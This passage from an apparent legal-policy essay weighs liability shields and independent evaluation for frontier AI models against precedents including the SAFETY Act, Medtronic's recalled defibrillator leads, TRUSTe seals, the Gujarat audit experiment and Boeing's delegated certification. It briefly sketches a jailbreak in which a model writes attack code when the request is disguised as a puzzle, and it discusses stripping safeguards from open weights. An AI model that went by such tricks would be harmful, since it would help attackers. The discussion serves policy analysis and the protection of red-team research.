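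The new rule removed the hindsight problem but weakened the check on safety. Instead of DHS asking whether a change could make the product less safe, the seller now asks whether the product still fits a written description. If the description is only "X-ray scanner for baggage," the seller can switch to a cheaper sensor that misses more bombs and have nothing to report. DHS promised to make descriptions as precise as practicable, but that helps only if they include how well the product must perform. Under the 60-day limit, DHS can also extend protection to a worse product just by missing the deadline, which leaves victims to bear the losses from official delay.

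### Why old units stay protected

DHS deals with changing circumstances mainly by limiting how long a designation lasts. The term is five to eight years, and a seller can apply for renewal during the last two years. Three commenters wanted designations to last at least ten years or never expire. DHS refused because whether a technology qualifies for protection depends on the threats it faces and the insurance available, and both can change.

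But expiry affects only future sales. The maker of a detector sold during the term stays protected for as long as anyone uses it. If DHS issued a seven-year designation in 2020 and an airport bought a detector in 2026, the maker would still be protected if a new explosive got past the machine in 2040. Congress did nearly the reverse for small aircraft, whose makers are generally shielded from suits only once a plane is 18 years old.

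DHS reasoned that sellers need a guaranteed period of protection before they will put a product on the market. That reasoning is fair when nobody could have foreseen the explosive, but it is harder to defend once the maker learns that its old detectors miss it. Since DHS reads the Act to bar failure-to-warn claims against certified sellers, the threat of a lawsuit would not push the maker to tell the airport.

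### The Sprint Fidelis leads

An implanted defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms and corrects them with electric shocks delivered through wires called leads. The FDA approved Medtronic's Transvene lead system in 1993. Medtronic then brought out thinner leads by filing supplements, which are requests to change a device that already has premarket approval. The FDA is supposed to judge a supplement by the same standard as a new application. It approved the Sprint Fidelis lead through a supplement in June 2004, seven months after Medtronic applied.

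*In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2009), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, describes what patients say happened next. The court had to assume their account was true when it decided whether the case could proceed.

| Date | What the patients alleged |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Patients began to suffer painful, unnecessary shocks from fractured leads |
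| May 2007 | Medtronic asked to change the design, telling the FDA that this would make the leads more "robust" but not mentioning the failures |
| July 2007 | The FDA approved the change, but hospitals kept receiving and implanting the old version |
| September 10, 2007 | Medtronic filed more than 120 overdue reports of harm to patients |
| October 7, 2007 | Medtronic suspended sales without telling the FDA, doctors or the public |
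| October 15, 2007 | Medtronic recalled the leads |

About 257,000 of the leads were still in patients at the time of the recall. Medtronic could stop selling the leads, but replacing an implanted one required another medical procedure.

The district court dismissed every claim. Judge Loken (2010), in *In re Medtronic*, upheld that result for a federal appeals court. He relied on *Riegel*, the ruling that protects devices with premarket approval, and his reasons show how little a company's behavior after approval can matter:

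- **Warnings.** The FDA had approved specific warnings, so a state could not demand more. Even if federal law allowed Medtronic to add a warning by itself, a state could not turn that permission into a duty.
- **Old stock.** The FDA had not told Medtronic to stop selling the original leads after approving a new version, so a state could not require it to stop either.
- **Late reports.** Federal rules required Medtronic to report failures, but only the federal government could enforce them.
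- **The recall.** The patients argued that Medtronic lost its protection when it recalled the leads. Both courts disagreed. A recall takes a product off the market without canceling its approval.

The patients also said that a welding method had weakened the leads. They could have sued if Medtronic had departed from the method the FDA approved, but the approved specifications were in confidential files, and the patients had obtained only heavily redacted copies. Judge Michael Melloy, dissenting on this point, would have let them see the full documents. He objected that the court was dismissing more than 200 potentially valid lawsuits "on a technicality." Loken accepted that this argument would have considerable force if one faulty lead had injured one patient. But these patients claimed that every lead was dangerous and had conceded that the FDA had doubtless authorized the welding, so he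 thought they were really attacking the FDA's decision.

The Sprint Fidelis was a modified product, and according to the patients, the FDA missed a danger when it reviewed the modification. Requiring approval for every modification is therefore not enough if the reviewer does not test what the modification does. Robert Hauser, an outside doctor at the Minneapolis Heart Institute, investigated the fractures with colleagues and took their concerns to both Medtronic and the FDA. The patients' most troubling allegations concern what Medtronic did after that, and the court dismissed the case without determining whether they were true.

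### Drug makers' duty to strengthen warnings

A drug maker in Medtronic's position would have had a much weaker defense. Under *Wyeth v. Levine*, the maker of a brand-name drug can be liable for failing to strengthen a warning, because it can make that change based on "newly acquired information" about a danger before the FDA reviews it.

In *Merck v. Albrecht*, more than 500 women said that Merck had failed to warn them that Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, could lead to unusual fractures of the thigh bone, according to Sills Cummis' *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures," but the FDA rejected it. An article published by New York University's Engelberg Center says the agency thought the phrase suggested a relatively minor risk. The FDA invited Merck to reword the warning and resubmit it, but Merck withdrew the proposal. The article says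 Merck could also have added a warning about the more serious fractures on its own initiative.

Merck argued that the FDA's refusal blocked the women's claims. In 2019 all nine justices voted to send the case back to the lower court. The Court held that Merck's defense depended on whether a fully informed FDA had rejected the warning that state law required, and that a judge, not a jury, should normally decide this, according to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*. A drug maker therefore cannot protect itself by proposing a poorly worded warning and giving up when the regulator objects.

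The preemption clause covers devices but not drugs, so a device maker that learns of a danger after approval can stay silent with less fear of a lawsuit than a drug maker can. This difference does not depend on whether the company had the power to warn, which Loken was willing to assume Medtronic had.

A duty to warn would still do little for the hospitals in the AI example, because they did not use the model and could not have switched it off. The equivalent duty for an AI developer would be to repair the safeguard or withdraw the version that lacks it.

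### Changes to an AI model

AI models can develop all three kinds of defect, sometimes within weeks of release. The developer may update the model. A customer may fine-tune it (train it further on the customer's own data), which can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Either of them may also connect the model to new tools. A model that passed review as a chatbot becomes more dangerous when it can run code and log in to other computers, even though its files are identical to those the evaluator tested.

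DHS's rule on buyers' changes is a useful starting point, because it would be unfair for a developer to lose protection when a customer secretly removed a safeguard. But many developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so they agree to the change, do the training themselves and can test the result. Under DHS's wording, they would have to report a fine-tuned model that no longer fit its approved description. A customer that adds tools to a model can test the combination better than the developer can, and a safe harbor could make the customer responsible for that testing.

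A newly found way of defeating a safeguard is harder to classify. Suppose someone discovers in May that the model will write attack code if the request is disguised as a puzzle. The weakness already existed in March, so it could count as something the evaluator missed. But if nobody had thought of the trick in March, it could also count as a change in the world since then. If the law protected developers in only one of these cases, lawyers would argue at length over which one applied.

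It would be simpler to ask whether the evaluator had tested that kind of trick. If not, the approval would not cover it. Losing the shield would not make the developer liable, because the hospitals would still have to prove negligence, and a developer that had no reasonable way to anticipate the trick would have a good defense. That defense would weaken if the developer learned of the trick and left the model unchanged.

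A term of five to eight years would be far too long for these approvals, given how quickly Brundage and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date. DHS's principle that expiry affects only future sales would also need adapting, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers supplies the service anew each day. Lawmakers could treat every use after expiry as a new sale. Liability protection for new harm would then end on the expiry date, and the developer could avoid the liability risk by switching off the old model.

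### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. They can later remove the download, but they cannot update, monitor or switch off the copies people already have. Those people can also remove the safeguards and share the altered model.

When a developer runs the model itself, revoking its protection gives it a reason to fix the problem or take the model down. With open weights, revocation can change who pays for later harm but cannot stop it. Even in the Sprint Fidelis recall, doctors could find most of the patients, but nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of an open model.

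If lawmakers followed DHS's approach, copies released during the approved term would keep their protection forever. The developer would not be liable for a serious flaw discovered a month after release, however long attackers exploited it. Lawmakers could instead let revocation end protection for future harm from copies already released. The developer would then face suits over attacks it could no longer prevent. The threat of such suits would be useful mainly before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private, but it might also discourage open releases that help researchers and small companies.

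Ordinary negligence law offers a reasonable compromise because liability depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it acted. If the developer released the weights without checking how easily someone could remove the safeguards, the hospitals could cite that as evidence of negligence. If it checked carefully and attackers later invented a new way to remove them, it might owe nothing even without a shield.

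DHS's notice rule would work badly for open models. Many open licenses expressly permit users to modify the model, which might count as consent. If it does, the developer would have to report changes made by people it doesn't know.

### Who should have reported the April update

Suppose the developer in the hospital case shipped its update on April 10, the attack took place on June 10, and the certifier withdrew its approval on June 20. Nobody noticed that the update had weakened a safeguard, so the developer would have had nothing to report under a duty to report known problems.

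The developer could have prevented the attack by telling its evaluator before April 10 that the update affected a safeguard and sharing the results of repeating the March tests. The evaluator could then have objected while the old version was still running. Notifying a government office and waiting for a reply might have achieved much less. If the developer had notified DHS on April 10 under the 2006 rule, the department would have had until June 9, the day before the attack, to respond. If it had not responded by then, its silence would have confirmed the developer's protection.

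If the developer discovers the problem only after release, it should immediately tell the evaluator and the responsible regulator, and restore the old safeguard or restrict the model while it works on a repair. It should be more careful about what it tells the public, since details could help attackers before the repair is ready. The RISE Act would allow 30 days for updating documents, which is too long for this purpose. A developer that discovered the weakness on May 20 would have until June 19, nine days after the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is closer to what is needed, although a report made after an incident comes too late to protect the first victims.

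Whether the hospitals can sue then depends on the date from which the developer loses its protection.

| Protection ends | Can the hospitals sue? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| June 20, when the certifier withdraws approval | No | The victims whose losses exposed the problem get nothing |
| When the developer learns of the weakness | No, if it learned only from the attack | The developer gains by not looking |
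| April 10, when it ships the update without repeating the tests | Yes | The rules must specify which updates need testing |
| March, when the model passed | Yes | The developer loses protection for a period when it did nothing wrong |

April 10 is the best choice. The bar association's objection to retroactive loss of protection was strong because sellers could not tell in advance which changes a court would call significant. The objection is much weaker if protection depends on repeating a named set of tests before shipping any update that could affect a safeguard, because the developer knows on April 10 whether it has done that. Strictly speaking, the developer would not lose anything retroactively, because the April version would never have qualified.

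If the developer had repeated the tests honestly and they had missed the weakness, it should keep its protection for the risks those tests covered until it learned, or should have learned, of the problem. Otherwise it would gain little from testing. It should lose protection back to March only if it deceived the evaluator to obtain the original approval.

In a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball suggested a different form of retroactive liability, in which companies could be liable for past harms "egregious enough to trigger their certification being revoked." The hospitals could then sue only if the certifier revoked the developer's entire certification over the April lapse, and it might consider that punishment excessive. If protection applied separately to each version, the hospitals could sue over the untested April update while the developer kept its protection for the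 versions it had tested.

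## Who should test, and who should pay the tester?

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a financial reason to pass the developer's models. Suppose the evaluator in the hospital case charges $2 million a year and normally keeps a client for five years. If it fails the March model, it could lose $10 million in fees to a more lenient rival. If it wrongly passes the model, an attack would mainly harm hospitals it has never dealt with. Its reputation gives it some reason to be strict, but attacks are rare, and the public may never learn that a better test would have prevented one.

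Immunity makes this conflict worse. Without a shield, a developer that releases a dangerous model may owe its victims damages, so it has a reason to want an accurate evaluation. If a pass brings immunity, it is valuable to the developer even when it is wrong. Suppose a pass is worth $5 million a year to a developer because it reassures customers, and immunity would remove another $40 million a year in expected damages. The most the developer would pay for a pass then rises from $5 million to $45 million a year, and if its model is dangerous, only a lenient evaluator can sell it one.

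### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their readings to the regulator.

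The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors were making numbers up.

The researchers put about half of 473 plants under a new system:

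- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 50% more than the least accurate ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system made false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

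The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed, but they found some evidence from outside the randomized comparison that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

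AI evaluation differs from the Gujarat audits in two ways that matter here. First, an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions twice with the same instrument, but there is no such measurement of whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, even though an evaluator can repeat a fixed set of attacks on a safeguard. Second, few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment would mean little with only three qualified evaluators, but a regulator could still choose among them so that a developer could not replace an evaluator for giving it bad news.

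### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, which sold websites privacy seals to display, shows what can happen when the client pays and nobody repeats the test. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm Edelman advised, whose software checked websites for spam, spyware and scams. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

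Edelman attributes the gap to adverse selection, meaning that the sites most eager to buy a seal were the ones with something to hide. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so a bad site could get a seal almost as easily as a good one. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that complicated sites are more likely both to buy seals and to fail automated tests.

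TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. It could also fairly object that SiteAdvisor penalized behavior that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman accepts that the two standards differed, but argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

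The Better Business Bureau ran a stricter privacy seal, and only three of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy. That number is too small to prove that strictness worked. The program had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in January 2006. A careful certifier can evidently lose business to a quick one even if its certificates mean more.

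In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, brought a case alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped, and did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

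### Federal oversight of private certifiers

TRUSTe also certified websites under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. COPPA's certification program closely resembles the licensed verification that Ohio's AI bill would create. The FTC approves private certifiers, websites pay them, and the FTC treats a certified site as complying with its rule. The main difference is that COPPA certification protects a site from the regulator, not from lawsuits by people it has injured.

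In 2021, two decades after the rule took effect, the FTC removed a certifier for the first time. It had warned Aristotle, one of seven approved certifiers, that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle withdrew after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. According to the FTC, the agency's consumer protection chief saw "a clear conflict of interest" when websites fund the organizations that police them. One removal in 20 years could mean that the other certifiers did good work or that the FTC rarely looked closely.

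IAPP's *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, suggested replacing "lifetime approvals" with regular reviews and restricting the consulting services that certifiers' affiliates sell to members. When an affiliate sells a member advice, the certifier may end up assessing practices that the affiliate recommended.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took a milder approach. Certifiers must now publish lists of the sites and services they have certified. Their annual reports to the FTC must describe their business model, explain how they decide whether to discipline members, and include the consumer complaints they receive. Every three years, they must report on the technology they use to assess members. The FTC did not add rules on conflicts of interest because it expects the fuller reports to help it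 spot problems.

The FTC also declined to make certifiers publish their assessments because it worried that publicity would discourage them from recording problems that a website needed to fix. That concern is reasonable, but keeping assessments private makes checks by the regulator more important. Gujarat's regulator received a report on every audited plant, and many of the reports were false. The 2025 changes give the FTC more material to review but don't require anyone to repeat a sample of the certifiers' inspections.

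### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single sensor gave false readings, and flight control software reacted by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

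The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the plane met federal requirements. The committee found that these employees sometimes failed to give the FAA important safety information, according to AirInsight. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that the company did not make adequate design changes.

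The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the inspector general also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make the employees independent enough of the company.

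Engine testing had a similar problem. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about having to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass the same tests.

AI developers' own staff will always do much of the testing, because they have the model first and know it best. But the Boeing case is a strong argument against letting their findings earn immunity. The FAA's certificate did not shield Boeing from lawsuits over its designs, so the company already had much to lose from a crash, yet warnings still failed to reach the regulator. At a minimum, an AI developer's safety staff would need a protected way to report concerns directly to the government.

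### The independence rules in the AI bills

The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives and the Ohio General Assembly's bill both rely on private independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each would require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a license. Neither bill defines independence, and an IVO that earns all its income from AI developers may have trouble showing that it is independent. Regulators would have to write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest.

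Both bills leave out the central change in the Gujarat experiment, because the developer would still choose its IVO and neither bill sets up a common pool to pay for the work. The FRONTIER Act does have some useful protections:

- The IVO must send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
- The department can order a new assessment to reproduce or validate the findings.
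- The IVO must describe any limits the developer placed on its access.
- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The department's power to order a new assessment resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill does not specify how often the department should use it. IVOs might take the threat of a new assessment more seriously if the department had to recheck a random fifth of their tests.

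The FRONTIER Act also requires large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The bill does not apply this payment rule to IVOs directly. Even under the rule, a developer can punish a critical auditor by hiring someone else the following year.

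The threat of losing its license gives an IVO a reason to be careful. In Ohio, the attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if a product it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. The IVO could lose its license even if it had worked carefully, although the attorney general could let it fix the problem first if the public interest required it. After an attack, the IVO would therefore have a strong reason to deny that the model had played any part. The hospitals would gain little from revocation, because the developer's presumption depends on whether a licensed IVO had verified the model when the injury occurred.

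The FRONTIER Act handles this better. An IVO can keep its license even if models it verified turn out to be too dangerous, provided it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rewards IVOs for reporting problems in writing. It could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

Ohio's bill would also let an IVO change its testing methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. An IVO competing for clients could make a test easier and use the easier version for months before anyone stopped it.

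### Government testers

A government tester does not depend on developers for income, and it may know about threats unknown to private evaluators. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

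The arrangement would be a poor basis for a liability shield. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If a court doesn't know what the government tested, it can't tell which claims a favorable result should block. Thirty days is also short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent studying the pace of research at Anthropic.

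Government testers have conflicts of interest too. Officials may want to help a domestic company beat a foreign rival, punish a company that has displeased them, or avoid delaying a model that their own agencies want to use. The FRONTIER Act would limit some of their discretion. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give written reasons for a final order, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The bill would prohibit the government from using other powers, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of such a risk.

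| Tester | Main advantage | Main conflict of interest | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Know the model best and can test it first | The developer controls their pay and careers | A protected way to report to the regulator |
| Licensed IVO | Can build expertise across several developers | It needs clients to hire it again | Assignment by the regulator, pay from a common pool and repeat tests |
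| Government | Does not depend on fees and can require fixes | Political pressure and the government's own use of AI | Published methods and written reasons |

These testers can check one another. The developer's staff could run the first tests, an IVO chosen by the regulator could judge the results, and government testers could repeat a random sample of the tests. A levy on large developers could pay for the IVO's work. Developers would probably object to showing trade secrets to an evaluator they did not choose. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting developers impose narrow confidentiality and security rules on IVOs.

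### Should evaluators pay for careless passes?

Edelman suggests that a certifier that fails to take reasonable care could be liable for negligence. Edelman argues that certifiers now earn a fee for each approval and can largely ignore the consequences of a mistaken one. If the hospitals could sue the evaluator over a careless pass, it would have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit against its interest in keeping a client.

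An evaluator that earns $2 million from a review could owe $1 billion in damages. A small nonprofit could not pay that, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Careful evaluators might leave the field, while companies with few assets might stay because they have little to lose. Evaluators might also write vaguer reports to avoid statements that a plaintiff could later prove wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would solve this problem by giving IVOs near-total immunity, but that goes too far. The Act would prohibit an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in a report, yet its fines for verification failures apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk its license and perhaps prosecution under other laws, while a merely careless one would risk little more than its license.

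Ohio's bill does not mention IVOs' own liability, so ordinary state law would apply. Courts sometimes let an injured third party sue a careless inspector, for instance when someone relied on the inspection instead of taking other precautions. The hospitals might be able to sue for physical damage, but probably not for lost revenue alone.

Each bill on its own leaves victims someone to sue, because the FRONTIER Act protects the IVO but not the developer, and Ohio's bill does the reverse. If both became law, an IVO with both licenses could give a developer Ohio's presumption while having federal immunity itself. Victims of an attack large enough to count as catastrophic under the federal bill could then find it very hard to recover anything from either company.

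A better rule would make the evaluator's protection depend on the developer's. If passing the evaluation does not shield the developer, victims can sue the company that released the model, and there is a good case for protecting an honest evaluator. If passing does shield the developer, the evaluator should be liable for carelessness up to a fixed limit and be required to insure that amount. With a limit of $20 million, the evaluator in the hospital case could lose ten times its annual fee, which is enough to encourage care but might still be insurable. That amount would cover only 2% of the hospitals' loss, so they would still need another source of compensation.

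### Protecting researchers nobody hired

Independent researchers can find flaws that a developer's chosen evaluator misses, but they take a legal risk. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and the company can close the account of a researcher who tries. Researchers also worry about being sued under computer crime and copyright laws.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for work done in good faith and under accepted rules for reporting flaws. Unlike the safe harbors developers want for themselves, this one protects the people looking for a danger and does not stop anyone from suing over the harm the danger causes.

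The proposal has made more progress in voluntary policies than in law. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors are not supposed to charge good-faith security researchers with violating the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that invite outsiders to find security flaws, published a standard promise to protect AI researchers, which companies can adopt.

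The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious incidents to the Commerce Department confidentially, but it would not protect the testing that uncovers a flaw before an incident occurs. Ohio's bill doesn't protect independent researchers either. Lawmakers could add such protection to either bill without taking anything from victims. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, they would need to attach conditions, such as duties to report the flaw promptly to the developer, avoid other people's data, and keep attack instructions private until the developer has had time to fix the flaw.

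## Does a shield make companies more careful or less?

A shield's effect on a company's care depends largely on what the company could lose without one. The economist Shavell showed in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) that neither lawsuits nor regulation produces the right amount of care by itself. Regulators get their standards wrong because they don't know enough about the risks. The threat of a lawsuit is too weak because victims may never sue, or the company may be unable to pay them in full. Shavell concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

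In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell lists four things that should decide how much a society relies on each:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether it would actually face a suit
- what each system costs to run

A safe harbor usually replaces the threat of a lawsuit with a review. For frontier AI, there are reasons to rely on liability and reasons to regulate. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favors liability. The reasons to regulate are that a bad enough attack could cost more than a developer owns, and that victims may be unable to find out which model the attacker used.

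### A worked example

Suppose a firm's product could do $1 billion of harm to other people, and the firm can choose how careful to be.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Moderate | $10 million | 2% | $20 million | $30 million |
| High | $20 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $25 million |

If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, it bears the total in the last column, so it chooses high care.

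Now suppose that moderate care is enough to pass a test that brings immunity. The firm spends $10 million on moderate care and stops there, because high care would cost more and gain it nothing. Compared with high care, this saves the firm $10 million but raises expected harm by $15 million and makes the harm four times as likely.

A firm with only $300 million to lose, however, is more careful with a shield. Without one, taking no care has an expected cost of $15 million (5% of $300 million), compared with $16 million for moderate care and $21.5 million for high care, so the firm takes no care. If passing the test brings immunity, moderate care costs only $10 million, so the firm takes moderate care to pass the test, and the chance of harm falls from 5% to 2%.

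Victims of the poorer firm can be better off with the shield even though they lose the right to sue. Without it, they face a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss and could recover at most $300 million, so their expected loss is $35 million. With it, they recover nothing, but their expected loss falls to $20 million. Victims of the richer firm would be fully compensated without the shield, but with it they also face an expected loss of $20 million.

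Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same reasoning to AI. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a developer, any further harm costs it nothing more. Whether a developer resembles the rich firm or the poor one depends on the size of the accident. The largest developers could probably pay for the $1 billion hospital attack, so immunity would remove an effective deterrent. They could not pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars, and a review that forced them to take precautions might do more good than the threat of a lawsuit. This is the best incentive argument for shielding developers from catastrophic claims, as the Illinois bill would, but it works only if developers must take real precautions to qualify, and the bill requires only two documents.

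A damages cap weakens the incentive less than immunity does. Suppose the richer firm can owe at most C if it passes the test. Moderate care then costs it $10 million plus 2% of C, and high care costs $20 million plus 0.5% of C. High care is cheaper only if 1.5% of C is more than $10 million, so C must exceed about $667 million. With a cap of $200 million, moderate care would cost the firm $14 million and high care $21 million. If the firm got that cap without having to pass any test, its cheapest option would be to take no care, which would cost it $10 million.

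Shavell's advice to use both regulation and liability also works in this example. If the law requires moderate care from everyone and leaves liability in place, the poorer firm has to meet that standard, and the richer firm still takes more care than required to avoid being sued.

| Rule | Firm that can pay $1 billion | Firm with $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no test | High care | No care |
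| Immunity for passing a voluntary test of moderate care | Moderate care | Moderate care |
| Immunity for passing a voluntary test of high care | High care | No care |
| Mandatory moderate care, with full liability | High care | Moderate care |

The poorer firm ignores the harder voluntary test because immunity would cost it $20 million, which is more than the $15 million it expects to lose by doing nothing.

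These results depend on several assumptions. The firm knows the odds, cares only about its average costs, has no insurance and would not lose customers after an accident. The test measures care perfectly. Victims always sue and always win, whether or not the firm was careless.

The assumption about victims' chance of winning matters most. If they would win only half the time, even the richer firm would choose moderate care without a shield, because that would cost it $20 million, compared with $22.5 million for high care and $25 million for no care. Immunity would then leave the firm's care unchanged and take away the victims' compensation. The richer firm would choose high care only if victims had at least a two-thirds chance of winning. Under a negligence rule that treated high care as enough to avoid liability, the cap would need to exceed $500 million rather than $667 million, because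 a firm that took high care would pay only the $20 million for that care.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

Before 1994, the makers of small planes could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, including some from the 1930s that were still flying. By then Cessna and Beech had stopped production and Piper had gone bankrupt, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, which bars suits against the manufacturer over accidents more than 18 years after the plane's first delivery. It covers planes certified for fewer than 20 passengers that are not flying scheduled passenger service. Each new part has its own 18-year limit, so a victim can still sue over a two-year-old part in a 30-year-old plane.

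A manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly misled the FAA, or concealed or withheld information that it had to provide. The information must be relevant to the plane's performance, maintenance or operation, and connected to the victim's injury. Unlike the SAFETY Act's fraud exception, which covers only the original application, this one also covers a manufacturer's continuing duties to the FAA after the plane is in service. A company that hides a newly discovered defect can therefore lose its shield.

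The law restricts lawsuits by people who chose to fly in an old plane, but not by people who weren't on board. If a 40-year-old plane crashes into a house, the family inside can still sue the manufacturer.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can't sue the manufacturer. They sampled 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry and used accident records from 1982 to 2003 to compare planes older than 18 with younger ones, before and after the law, adjusting for age, model and year of manufacture. A plane's chance of an accident fell by about 11% once its manufacturer was shielded from suits. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed almost the same decline. When they reran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the decline was not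 simply a result of planes reaching 18. The published version put the fall at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution.

The likely explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident. After the law took effect, owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. Pilots also seem to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans more often, though the evidence for this comes only from planes that had accidents.

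Supporters of AI safe harbors can't use this result to show that immunity makes manufacturers more careful. The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the behavior of owners and pilots. Their model predicts that a company facing less liability will normally invest less in safety. It doesn't determine whether customers' extra care would make up for that.

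Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way that liability could make flying more dangerous. They estimate that rising liability costs cut sales of new small planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They also estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led some buyers to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Similarly, if liability made commercial AI models expensive, users could turn to downloadable models with weaker safeguards. The effect of an aging fleet is less relevant to AI, because developers replace their models within months.

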